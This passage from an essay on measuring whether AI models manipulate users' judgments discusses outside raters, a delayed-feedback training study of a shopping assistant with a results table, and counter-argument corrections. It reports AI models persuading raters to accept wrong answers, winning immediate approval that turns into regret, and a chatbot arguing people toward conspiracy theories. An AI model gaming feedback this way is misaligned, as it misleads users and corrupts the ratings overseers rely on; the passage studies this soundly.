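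Asking people who haven't talked to the assistant seems simpler, but the results so far are mixed. Williams and colleagues point out that outside raters are harder to target than users because the model usually has no information about them. But a persuasive answer also influences the raters who read it, which is how Wen and colleagues' evaluators came to accept so many wrong answers. Raters gather evidence better if they can check the sources and have time to do so. Even then, they can judge whether the assistant described the charge accurately, but not how much this user minds a burden on poorer drivers.

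Delayed feedback has the best experimental support. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant, using another model in place of human raters. This model rated one version's conversations as soon as they ended, and the other's after seeing a simulation of what happened next, such as whether the television the customer bought had the resolution they needed. The researchers then tested both versions on 200 people.

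| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share who regretted their purchase | 64% | 23% |

Straight after the conversation, customers couldn't tell the two assistants apart. The delay helped because nothing the assistant said could change the television's resolution. A year after the congestion charge starts, the user could likewise find out who pays and whether the air is cleaner. But she would weigh those outcomes by the values she holds then, so a delay can expose false claims without revealing a lasting change in her values.

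The assistant could also give her the best case for the other side and ask again. If she still supports the charge after hearing in detail what it would cost a night-shift cleaner, her support is better evidence of her own values than it was before. The nearest test is in the conspiracy experiments, which ended with a correction. In the first experiment, the correction more than reversed the effect of the chatbot's case for the theory. But those theories were mostly false. On a question of values, the same pattern might only mean that people sided with whichever case they heard last. The assistant could vary which side it presents last, which would even out the effect across many users but not remove it from any one user's answer.
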